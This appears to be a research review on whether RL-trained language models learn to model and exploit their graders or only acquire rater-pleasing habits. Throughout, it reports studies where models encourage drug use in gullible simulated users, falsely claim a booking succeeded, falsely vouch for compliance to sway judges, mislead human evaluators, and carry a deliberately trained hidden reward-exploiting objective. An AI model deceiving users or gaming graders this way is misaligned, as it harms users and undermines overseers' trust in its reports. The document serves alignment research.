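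expected reward = ρS + (1 − ρ)L.

Training can raise all three quantities. If training climbs the gradient of this formula, and each quantity follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, then the pressure toward more reward-seeking is ρ(1 − ρ)(S − L), and the pressure toward better local skill is (1 − ρ)L(1 − L).

In an invented example, reward-seeking starts out rare but better, with ρ = 0.01, S = 0.7 and L = 0.5. The pressure toward reward-seeking is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.002, while the pressure toward local skill is 0.99 × 0.25 ≈ 0.25, about 125 times as strong. Unless local skill is hard to learn, it will probably catch up before reward-seeking spreads. A policy can therefore lose the method that was better at the start, because it rarely uses that method and gets much more practice with the other.

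More tasks can reverse this. In the toy model, the effects of transfer add together. If reward-seeking transfers perfectly and local skill doesn't transfer at all, 125 identical tasks multiply the pressure toward reward-seeking by 125 and leave the pressure toward each local skill unchanged, so the two pressures start out equal. If ρ were 0.001 instead, it would take about 1,250 tasks. This compares only starting speeds, but the full toy model behaves similarly. Reward-seeking wins above a critical number of tasks, and that number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start.

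The researcher also simulated up to 10,000 tasks that differed in their starting skills and in how much they resembled one another. The pattern held as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skill. The result depends mostly on these two conditions, and both are assumptions. In real training, the advantage might be small or disappear early.

Varied training should strengthen any skill that is useful on many tasks, including skills like arithmetic that have nothing to do with graders, so wide transfer doesn't favor reward-seeking alone. Another objection is that reward-seeking may depend on local skill. A policy that can predict that the grader will reward working code must still be able to write the code, and if it can, reasoning about the grader may only add extra work. The researcher notes that reward-seeking would spread more easily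 if local skill also improved reward-seeking attempts, but that doesn't address the extra work. He recommends checking the quantities in small, purpose-built models before trusting the details. The increase in reward-seeking while OpenAI was training o3 fits the toy model's prediction, but several other explanations would also account for it.

### Users whom a policy can tell apart

An early experiment gave a model both an incentive to treat evaluators differently and a way to tell them apart. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, which were automated graders imitating people. In each round the model talked to these users, and training made well-rated conversations more likely and badly rated ones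 less likely.

In the setting that mixed two kinds of user, the policy played a therapist. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings when the policy encouraged something harmful, such as taking drugs. The others rated sensible advice highly. Before each conversation, the policy received a description implying that the user either was gullible and overdependent on the chatbot or made independent decisions.

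Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while advising the rest appropriately. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect would fade if the share were even smaller. They also gave one trained policy two cases that differed only in the user's character traits, and it responded helpfully to one user and harmfully to the other. The result did not depend on telling the policy outright that these users were gullible.

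In terms of the earlier example, p is 0.98. Giving everyone sensible advice would satisfy 98% of users, so a policy that treats them differently has to identify them correctly more than 98% of the time to score higher. The descriptions made this easy, but the policy could gain at most two percentage points. Training still achieved that gain, probably because raising the score with one group didn't require lowering it with the other. When descriptions separate the groups clearly, an update from a conversation with a gameable user mainly changes behavior toward similar users.

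This result shows that training can produce behavior targeted at a small group of evaluators. It is weaker evidence that the policy modeled them, because a rule such as "encourage users who sound dependent" would produce the same behavior. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular cue. A more decisive test would use someone who sounds dependent but hates being encouraged to take drugs, and give the policy good evidence of both.

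The policy's reasoning doesn't settle whether it models its raters or has learned a habit that pleases them. Williams and colleagues asked a policy trained with 10% gameable users to write private reasoning before it replied, which it had not done during training. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's description. In some cases it showed a willingness to manipulate the user, supposedly for the user's own benefit. It also sometimes gave the correct reason for treating that user differently. They call the pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning" and draw no firm conclusion from it. A learned habit, together with a justification for it, would explain most of this reasoning. The correct reasons are harder to explain that way, since nobody had trained the policy to state them.

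The experiment also shows that training may produce a habit even when the model rarely shows it at first. The starting model had already been through safety training and almost never behaved harmfully in the therapy setting, and the training method found new behavior only by random sampling. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Williams and colleagues suggest that the method was good at picking up small changes that increased reward.

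In another of their settings, the policy tried to book travel, but the booking tool failed and users couldn't see that it had. Users tended to give bad ratings when the policy admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The same false claim could exploit every user, so the policy would have gained nothing by telling them apart.

Ordinary RLHF with paid raters is usually closer to the booking case, because the policy generally knows nothing about the particular rater who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues conclude that it can then use only exploits that work on average across all the raters. In the example with p and q, a policy with no information about the evaluator's type can do no better than the best habit. It may still model the average rater, but on a familiar kind of task, doing so gets no more reward than a habit suited to the same average.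 The main exception is when the raters hold the conversation themselves, because their messages can reveal what they like.

In real use, a model isn't given a description of how gullible the user is. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) extended the comparison to less direct clues. When users ask whether to do something risky, the clue is how strongly their wording suggests they want validation. In political conversations, it is how entrenched the user's ideology appears. The grader is again a language model, which predicts the user's satisfaction from the whole conversation and the user's stated preferences. This kind of training can reward a policy for inferring what users are like from how they write. The study found that safety training affected how much harmful behavior the policy learned, but whether it reduced or increased that behavior depended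 on how the environment was designed.

### Judges that are easy to please

The online discussion that separated reflexes from reward-seeking also suggested when each develops. If a judge's preferences are the same everywhere and easy to satisfy, the policy needs only a habit. For example, if a language-model judge favors a certain phrase, the policy can use it with everyone without considering who it is talking to. Training on difficult tasks with different graders and unfamiliar obstacles favors a policy that can work out what will pass and try again when an attempt fails.

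The same reasoning applies to hacking. If every practice environment had the same security hole, a policy could learn the one command that exploits it without learning how to break out of environments in general. It would then type that command even where the command has no effect. Only varied environments would reward the general skill. This fits the view of Højmark and colleagues that reward-seeking varies with the kind of task.

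A good objection to the part about judges is that they must reward substance as well as flourishes. If a few flourishes were enough to satisfy them, training should have produced chatbots that offer little else, but current chatbots do engage with what people ask. Flourishes alone therefore leave some reward unclaimed, and a policy that pursues reward flexibly ought to seek the rest by cleverer methods, perhaps by trying to jailbreak the judge (writing text that makes it abandon its instructions). Users don't seem to see chatbots attempting this in ordinary conversation.

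Training may not favor cleverer methods when ordinary ones already work. Suppose a good answer with the usual flourishes wins approval 95% of the time, while an attack on the judge succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise earns nothing. Switching to the attack would lower the average reward. But on a programming task that the policy can solve honestly only 20% of the time, an equally reliable attack would raise its success rate to 90%. If so, exploitation should be most common on tasks at the limit of a policy's ability, whoever or whatever grades them. The agent trained on *Gaia2*'s checker learned to overwhelm its judge with strings of code, which shows that judges can be exploited too, and that an attack can be crude enough for a habit to carry it out.

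Some graders are also hard to predict. Developers can have a language model write separate criteria for each task, and train on realistic requests that give little sign of what they are. This lowers q in the earlier example. A policy that can't guess the criteria may do best by assuming they roughly describe what the user wants and doing the work. It would still be modeling its grader, but its behavior would look much like ordinary helpfulness as long as the criteria stayed hard to guess.

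## Which rater-pleasing habits has training produced?

The best-documented behaviors that feedback training produces are ones a short program can count, such as long answers, bold type, lists and closing claims of success. These counts show how much a policy's outputs have changed, but they are weaker evidence about whether the policy uses a model of its evaluator. Most of the studies that made these counts were designed to answer other questions.

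### Longer answers

Researchers paid attention to response length early. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained a language model using scores from a reward model rather than from people. The reward model was fitted to users' upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language model exploited the reward model by writing long responses of lower quality.

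The answers that raters prefer tend to be longer, which encourages a model trained on those preferences to write more. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and pick the better answer. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160, so the preferred answers were 20% longer. In a larger set of comparisons judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239 words, a 36% difference.

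These averages alone don't establish a bias, since a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needed. But a reward model fitted to such comparisons may learn to reward length itself, and a policy can add words more easily than knowledge. Because a single reward model scores everything the policy writes, p in the earlier example is effectively 1, and a policy that models the evaluator gets no more reward than one that habitually writes long answers.

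### Assertive answers

Training on human feedback should reward a firm tone if raters find fewer mistakes in firm answers. To test this, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarize news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to make the models respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" in some cases and cautiously and uncertainly in others, and in the rest they didn't specify a tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors they saw, and the researchers then annotated 300 examples themselves to estimate the actual number of errors.

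The crowdworkers missed factual errors in every condition, and missed more when the tone was assertive. Compared with the authors, they underestimated the share of outputs containing a factual error by 5 percentage points for cautious outputs, 16 for outputs with no instruction about tone, and 22 for assertive ones. They also underestimated the share of outputs that distorted the material in the request, by 8, 11 and 17 points. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in those with no tone instruction, whereas the authors found fewer, probably because cautious outputs were shorter and contained fewer claims.

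Overall ratings seem to have the same bias. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an output sounded and how highly other crowdworkers rated its quality. In a separate analysis, refusing to answer lowered an output's rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model fitted to ratings like these would get a stronger signal about tone than about factual accuracy.

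The evidence that training turns raters' bias into a habit is weaker than the evidence for the bias itself. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models in the study. The least assertive for its quality was a model from Cohere, where two of the three authors worked. These models differ in size, data and developer, so preference training is only one possible explanation, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Even a clear difference between finished models wouldn't show what inside those models determines their tone.

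### Bold type and lists

Formatting allows a cleaner test because an experimenter can remove the bold type from an answer without changing its words. Zhang and colleagues made 200 such pairs for each of several features and had graders choose between the two versions. A grader with no preference would pick the formatted version half the time. Counting ties as half, GPT-4 Turbo picked it 90% of the time for bold type, 76% for lists and 87% for emojis. One widely used reward model also favored bold type, picking it 96% of the time, but it picked emojis only 15% of the time. After another group retrained that model to remove other biases, it picked lists 84% of the time, up from 69%.

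The evidence that human raters prefer lists and bold type is weaker. In the Chatbot Arena comparisons, 39% of preferred answers and 32% of rejected ones contained lists, while 8% of preferred answers and 5% of rejected ones contained bold type. But those answers also differed in content, so formatting may not explain the preferences.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favor a format. They first removed every comparison containing that format from the training set. The resulting reward model picked bold versions 57.5% of the time and list versions 51%. Next they added comparisons in which the formatted version always won. When these made up 0.7% of the data, a few hundred comparisons, the reward model picked bold versions 88% of the time and list versions 77.5%. When they made up only 0.14%, it still picked list versions 71.5% of the time.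 The added pairs differed in almost nothing but format and all favored the formatted version, so the same share of biased judgments in ordinary data would probably have a smaller effect.

The preference also affected the policies. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt, had a reward model rank them, and trained the policy to prefer the best to the worst. They did this with four reward models, and all four policies used more bold type and more lists than the model they started from, including the policy whose reward model was trained on no comparisons with either format.

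Methods that keep sampling and scoring new answers during training increased formatting more than the one-off method did. After a single round on 20,000 prompts, one such method produced about as much formatting as the one-off method did on 60,000, and later rounds produced more. As with flattery, a model can reach heavier formatting by small steps.

The experiment shows that a preference in a few hundred comparisons can shape a policy's style. It wasn't designed to test whether the policies learned a habit or modeled their evaluators, and training never rewarded them for using different formats for different readers.

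### Policies that vouch for themselves

Some developers give the judge a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for the task, to limit the influence of tone and layout. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) found that a policy trained this way can learn to produce statements that it has met the criteria.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with four rubric-based rewards. Two were versions of their new system, ReVeR, whose judge scores one response at a time and can run a short program to check things like word counts. The other two, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, were earlier systems that Liu and Wang had helped develop. Their judges compare two responses without running programs. For training, they used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response with others written for the same prompt.

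Liu and Wang then tested the policies on two instruction-following benchmarks, one with 541 prompts and one with 1,200. The instructions concern things like length, wording and capitalization.

| Reward used in training | Ends with a summary or self-assessment (of 541) | Explicitly claims compliance there (of 541) | States compliance (of 1,200) | Capitalization constraints failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
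| None (starting model) | 10 | 1 | 14 | 4% |
| Rubric-RM | 17 | 1 | 47 | 34% |
| Rubric-ARM | 133 | 56 | 228 | 63% |
| ReVeR, first version | 15 | 2 | 20 | 7% |
| ReVeR, second version | 23 | 2 | 25 | 4% |

The policy trained with Rubric-ARM ended about a quarter of its responses on the first benchmark with a summary or self-assessment. On the second, 19% of its responses included a statement that it had complied. It also opened 117 of the 541 responses with a bold line or a heading, compared with 17 for the starting model.

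Under strict scoring, these additions lowered the share of prompts on which the policy followed every instruction from 72.1% to 63.4%. A more lenient score also accepts a response that passes once its first line, last line or emphasis is removed. By that measure the policy reached 75.4%, slightly better than the starting model's 74.5%. The policy had evidently kept the ability to follow the instructions, but broke them with the text it added around its answers. For instance, if a user asks for lower case only, a response fails if it ends with a sentence that declares success and begins with a capital letter.

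The policy scored higher with another grader, the language model that compares answers to difficult requests in the Arena-Hard benchmark. It gained 9.1 points over the starting model, but only 2.5 points after a statistical correction for style.

Liu and Wang suggest that claims of compliance sway a judge that can check them only by reading. In their example, a user wanted the letter p to appear at least 15 times, and one response had 16 while the other had 13. Rubric-ARM's judge preferred the one with 13 in all six comparisons, and in one of them it wrote that only this response met the requirement. A judge that can't count may well be swayed by such claims. But Rubric-RM's judge also only reads, and the policy trained with it hardly ever claimed compliance, though it too failed many capitalization constraints. Rubric-ARM was the better judge by the usual standard, agreeing with known preferences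 66.3% of the time on average, against 63.9% for Rubric-RM.

Chance may have contributed, since Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, and a closing claim that happened to appear in a few winning responses early on could have spread. The training method matters too. When they used Rubric-ARM only to pick the best and worst of eight sampled responses, and trained on those pairs, strict accuracy rose slightly, to 73.9%.

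The counts don't show whether the policy was modeling a doubtful reader when it vouched for its own work, though vouching looks like an appeal to one. The policy made its claims on benchmarks where a program checks most of the instructions and a claim can only do harm. A policy that modeled this checker would have dropped the claims. But the prompts didn't indicate who or what would do the checking, so a policy that was still modeling its training judge would have kept them, and so would a policy with a habit.

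Sorting the claims in the same responses by type of instruction could help show whether the policy models its judge. If it models a judge who can't count, it should claim success more often on letter counts than on answering in Spanish, which the judge can check at a glance. If claims followed both kinds of instruction equally often, they would look more like a stock phrase. Deleting the closing claims from otherwise identical responses would also show whether they affect the judge's verdict.

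### Credit for what the answer doesn't say

Self-certification is an unusually visible way to exploit a judge. Most undeserved credit comes from answers that merely look complete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the comparison of a weak and a strong judge described earlier, also tracked individual criteria during training. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured what share a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected.

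The share of the weak judge's new credits that were undeserved rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Policies with two and four times as many parameters showed almost the same increase on the medical questions. The share can rise because undeserved credits become more common or because the policy runs out of real improvements.

The researchers used a language model to sort 53,447 undeserved credits by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated, and in 29%, it accepted something related to the criterion but different. These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes.

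If a policy were learning one judge's particular weaknesses, we might expect the mix of mistakes to shift toward those that judge made most readily. The stable mix better fits a general habit, perhaps touching on every relevant topic without committing to much about any of them. I would not put much weight on this, because the categories are broad and a policy could become quite skilled at exploiting one judge while staying within them.

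Training with a strong judge didn't solve the problem either. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, but judges without it preferred the untrained model's. The trained policy had improved mostly on completeness and on criteria about whether something is present, while its answers had become less accurate, concise and relevant. The researchers link these declines to longer answers with more claims, so a rubric that gives credit for mentioning things can bring back the habit of writing too much.

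One of their measurements comes close to testing what the policy knows about its grader. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled outputs, and compared the probability of those outputs with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average of [log π(output | prompt) − log π(output | prompt, rubric)],

where the average is per token. The gap is negative when reading the rubric changes what the policy writes. It approaches zero as the policy comes to write, without the rubric, what it would have written with it. In each of the four main training runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score (the correlations were between 0.91 and 0.97). With the weak judge, it stopped closing or widened again partway through training, while that judge's own score kept climbing. The policy was by then learning to satisfy the judge and no longer learning to satisfy the rubric.

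This comparison also changes the input, unlike the earlier one between beliefs b and b′, and any model that follows written instructions will respond to a rubric. A gap near zero could mean that the policy has learned to predict its grader's criteria or that it has habits that satisfy typical criteria.

### Wrong answers that convince people

In all the training runs described so far, automated graders supplied the reward, and nearly all the evaluation of the results was automated too. Wen and colleagues also trained against automated graders, but had people evaluate the policies' outputs. They wanted to know whether a policy that learns to exploit a stand-in for human judgment also misleads humans.

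One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The other task was programming. A pilot study found that people check a program with two or three simple tests, so the policy earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

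Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. The students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output came from the policy before or after training.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' verdict wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
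|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that training barely changed how often outputs were correct, but people approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward model, readers judged correctness less accurately than chance. Less effort doesn't explain this, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code. When the team trained policies on true correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people much less often.

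The trained policy's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, and they often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict and exploit those tests, which would be rater modeling. A simpler explanation is that the training reward covered only the easiest tests, people also write easy tests, and a program shaped to pass some easy tests will often pass others. The policy could therefore make errors that programmers seldom test for without representing any programmer.

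Wen and colleagues also tried a probe for deception on the programming policy. The method had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it in response to a trigger, but it did little better than chance on the new policy. This could be because the policy did not internally represent its code as misleading, or because the probe was measuring the wrong thing.

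### The missing stories

The question-answering result hasn't held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, set out to build on the experiment. They reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, whose score rose during training while accuracy drifted down. But their trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

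The cause was in the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens before showing it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that in 89% of training examples the shortened version lacked the information needed to answer the question. Neither reward model received any of the story, only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument. So the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models, unable to recognize it, could reward only how convincing the argument sounded.

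Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, which required a newer model with room for longer text. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose to over 70% instead of staying near 50%, and the score rose with it.

They slightly overstate their critique when they attribute all of the reward hacking to the missing text. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. Restoring the stories therefore explains the large gain in accuracy, but the change of model or prompts had already removed the original decline. They note that this makes the original result look fragile whichever change was responsible.

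They also reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. For programming, they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if this accounted for most of the effect. The programming result is therefore more reliable than the question-answering one.

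Wen and colleagues replied in a section of the same critique. They said that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate and that smaller developers often have to cut texts short. They also said that they had never prompted the policy to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They had withheld the passage from the grader to imitate people who lack the time to read it. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these choices, and that judges in the earlier work it drew on had help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

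The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary RLHF. The original paper says it studies "standard, innocuous practices", but a developer who wanted correct answers about a story would let the model read the story. The paper still supports a narrower finding that a policy that learned to sound convincing to a grader that lacked the story also convinced people who had the story and three minutes to consult it. The policy had usually not seen the relevant passage, so it was bluffing more than concealing something it knew.

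### What counting can establish

Different training runs with the same grader settled on different letters, so the choice of letter can't have reflected the grader's taste. It was probably an accident that nothing in training pushed against, made more likely by a starting model that already chose B 88.5% of the time in the version the critics checked. Repeating a training run is an inexpensive way to find out whether a behavior has anything to do with the evaluator. Liu and Wang did only one run, so it remains open whether self-certification depends on the evaluator.

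The policy trained with Rubric-ARM often vouches for itself, while those trained with ReVeR hardly ever do. If repeated runs gave the same result, they would show that the behavior depends on the grader used in training, but not that the finished policy consults a model of that grader. Testing that would require changing what the policy believes about the evaluator without changing the policy itself, and none of these studies did so.

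Suppose someone tried to distinguish a habit from a model of the rater only by counting how often a policy vouches for its own answers. They give it 541 prompts that mention a human reader and 541 that mention an automatic checker, and it vouches for itself in 25% of its responses to each set. This would favor a habit, especially if the same rate turned up across essays, code and medical advice. But with samples of that size, chance could hide a real difference of about 5 percentage points. If one response in thirty came from a process that always vouched to people and never to programs, the count would probably miss it.

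A larger sample would shrink that margin, but the main difficulty would remain. The policy could model each reader and still behave the same way toward both, either because it treated the prompts' description of the reader as unreliable or because it predicted that both readers would welcome the claim.

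## Can changed beliefs and new errors tell the two apart?

If a policy has only learned habits that please its raters, new information about an evaluator should not change its behavior. Researchers can test this by giving the policy a new belief about what its evaluator rewards, or by telling it about an evaluator error that training never taught it to exploit, and checking whether it acts on the information. The main such experiments involve automated graders, so they don't directly test whether a policy models the people who rate it.

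### Errors held out of training

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model about 52 invented flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit most of them. One invented flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. Another was that they give lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A language model wrote paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and other documents that treated the flaws as established facts, often citing a fictional Oxford study. The team then continued training Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic chat model, on these documents. This technique, called synthetic document finetuning, is meant to make a model believe what the documents claim. After this stage, the model knew about the flaws but exploited them about as often as before.

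Next, the team trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52. It first imitated responses that did so, and then underwent reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that really had those 47 flaws and was indifferent to the other five. The team removed any imitation example in which one of the five could have applied. To test the result, they gave the model ordinary chat requests and calculated, for each flaw,

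exploitation rate = responses that exploit the flaw / responses in which it could apply.

The rate rose for the 47 trained flaws, as expected, but also for the five held-out ones. Two other ways of choosing the five gave similar results.

We would not expect this if the model had learned only forty-seven separate habits. One held-out flaw was reward models' supposed liking for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself. Neither the imitation examples nor the reinforcement learning had encouraged such endings, and practice at putting chocolate in recipes would not teach a model to write them. The link between the two behaviors was that, according to the documents, reward models liked both.

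A general habit of adding things nobody asked for might explain part of the result. Many of the flaws involve such additions, like a film recommendation or a country's population, and a model that often makes them may start making others. Marks and colleagues checked this by repeating the training without the documents. The resulting models showed much less of the held-out behavior, so the generalization depended heavily on the documents.

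The model might also have learned to do whatever the Oxford study listed, whether or not reward models favored it. To test for this, the team put several news articles in the prompt, one of which reported a newly discovered flaw in reward models that was not among the 52, such as rewarding needless code blocks. They then asked about one of the other articles. The trained model tended to exploit the new flaw in its answer. It did this more than it followed the preferences of mathematicians, academic reviewers or other groups when the article described those instead, so it had not just become more suggestible. Neither the original model nor the one trained only on the documents showed this difference. By the criterion set out earlier, the trained model was adapting to evidence about its evaluator.

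This shows that a language model can acquire such a disposition, but not that ordinary training produces it. The team gave the model a catalog of flaws, demonstrated how to exploit nearly all of them, and rewarded it for doing so. Other models can learn about weaknesses in reward models from published research, but developers don't normally also give them systematic practice in exploiting those weaknesses. The experiment is best seen as building a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can check whether their tests detect it.

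### The same experiment with an open model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, whose parameters anyone can download. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For each prompt they sampled several answers, scored them by how many flaws they exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring. They then wrote 100 test prompts for each of five trained and five held-out flaws, and found that exploitation rose on both sets.

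A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not generalize to the held-out flaws. One possible reason is that a pair of answers shows what separates a high score from a low one, which a single answer to imitate does not. If so, the same knowledge and the same flaws can produce either a set of habits or something closer to a model of the evaluator, depending on the training method. One comparison can't establish this, and the original experiment used some imitation before reinforcement learning.

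In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found a possible trace of a shared mechanism inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into simpler features. One feature was active when the model quoted a population in parentheses, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, and also when it read the invented documents about these flaws. Separate habits would be less likely to share a feature like this. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded to chemistry and technical writing, and its activity alone doesn't show that it caused the behavior.

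### What auditors could work out

Marks and colleagues also trained their model to conceal its objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's parameters and training data. All three found the invented documents and used them to identify the objective, and the fastest team took 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send the model messages. After more than 70 researcher-hours, it had identified fewer than 15% of the relevant behaviors and had not found their cause.

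The fourth team kept finding odd behaviors but could not rule out that someone had trained the model to do each of them directly, which would have made them habits. The same problem limits any count of outputs. Access to the training data would have ruled out many such explanations, because most of the data looked like normal chat and lacked demonstrations of some of the behaviors. The secrecy training made this audit harder than it might be for a model that had never learned to hide anything. On the other hand, few real models will have been trained on documents that spell out their motives.

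### Why not state the belief in the prompt?

The easiest way to measure a disposition that nobody has planted is to tell a model what its grader likes and see whether it complies. Højmark and colleagues tried this with short programming tasks. They added a note to the prompt saying that the grader preferred one coding style while users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They then swapped the preferences and measured how much the model's style changed. They tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, one saved early in training and one saved late, and the later model GPT-5.5.

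Both o3 checkpoints shifted toward the grader's preference under nearly every version of the prompt, but they often ignored the note unless the prompt also told them to think about everyone's preferences. GPT-5.5's behavior was more erratic. With the note in the user's message, its style shifted toward the grader's preference by 19 and 40 percentage points in the two comparisons that involved the grader. When one added line labeled the task "subtle_bug", its style instead shifted away from that preference by 9 and 5 points.

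A model may, however, recognize the conflict as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Such a model would pass as loyal to users even though it was trying to please its evaluator. More often, according to Højmark and colleagues, the model reasons at length about what the test might be, and nobody can tell which consideration led to its answer.

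They also fault the method for not ranking the late checkpoint as more reward-seeking than the early one. When the note was in the user's message, the shift toward the grader and away from users was 56 points for the early checkpoint and 69 for the late one. When the note was elsewhere in the prompt, the early checkpoint usually shifted more. Five other prompt-based tests were just as inconclusive, with each checkpoint ahead on two and a tie on the other. But this argument is partly circular, because they were trying to find out whether reward-seeking had grown, and they acknowledge that the prompt results would fit whether it had or not. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its response to any note. The reversal in GPT-5.5 is a better reason to distrust the method, because adding one line to a prompt shouldn't change whom a model is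 trying to please.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the model the belief through synthetic document finetuning rather than through the prompt. Their documents describe the preferences of four "authorities": an automated OpenAI grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and an imaginary European law, included as a control that should have little effect. The preferences cover whether Python code should build a list in one compact expression or with a loop, use double or single quotation marks, and catch errors or let the program stop. Neither option is more correct in any of these cases, so a model has little reason to change its style except to suit someone.

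The documents describe what the authorities reward. They never describe a model complying, because the finetuned model might then just imitate that example.

The team first tried changing one authority's preference at a time. They tested this method on model organisms, each trained to please a particular authority, so they knew the right answer in advance. The method failed because each organism shifted its style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. In one example of the belief transfer described earlier, the organism trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required compact lists and reasoned that the leadership would want to comply.

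The remedy was to teach two opposed preferences at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers compact lists and users prefer loops, and the other copy learns the reverse. For each copy, the team used about 4,600 documents for each authority, matched in total length, and then gave both copies the same tasks. If R is the share of programs with compact lists, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers compact, users prefer loops) − logit R(grader prefers loops, users prefer compact),

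where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with users. A pure habit again gives a gap of zero.

The logarithm matters when one option is already very common. A rise from 50% to 60% is ten times as large in percentage points as a rise from 98% to 99%, but it is smaller in log-odds (0.4 against 0.7) because the second rise halves the number of exceptions. Without this adjustment, a model that nearly always writes compact lists would seem insensitive only because it had little room to write more of them. To avoid infinite values at 0% and 100%, the team added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count.

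### Does it find a known target?

The team tested the method on three model organisms made from gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. They placed the model in simulated workspaces where the grader, the users and the leadership wanted different things, and told it to serve one of them. They kept the runs in which it obeyed, rewrote its reasoning to make the loyalty seem its own, and trained a fresh copy on the result. In new workspaces, each organism acted for the party it was trained to serve in 67–72% of runs.

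On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified all three targets. For example, when the grader's and users' preferences were swapped, the share of compact lists written by the organism trained to please the grader changed by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the method again identified the grader and leadership targets, but the organism trained to please users slightly favored the grader on all three.

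Højmark and colleagues blame the organism more than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, so training had to reverse a preference in this organism but not in the others. It also learned its role least well. When asked directly whom it served, it named users 82% of the time, while the other two named their own targets 99% and 94% of the time. More varied training data reduced the problem in earlier trials. The organism also favored users more than the original model did on all four sets of tasks.

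This explanation is plausible, but it means that the sign of a gap doesn't reliably show whom a model favors. A small gap in the grader's favor may appear in a model trained to prefer users. The method is more reliable for comparing versions of the same model, because a bias in the documents should affect each version similarly. The model organisms also learned to favor their targets from fairly few examples, many of which included reasoning about the target's wishes. A disposition that arises on its own during reinforcement learning may be harder to detect.

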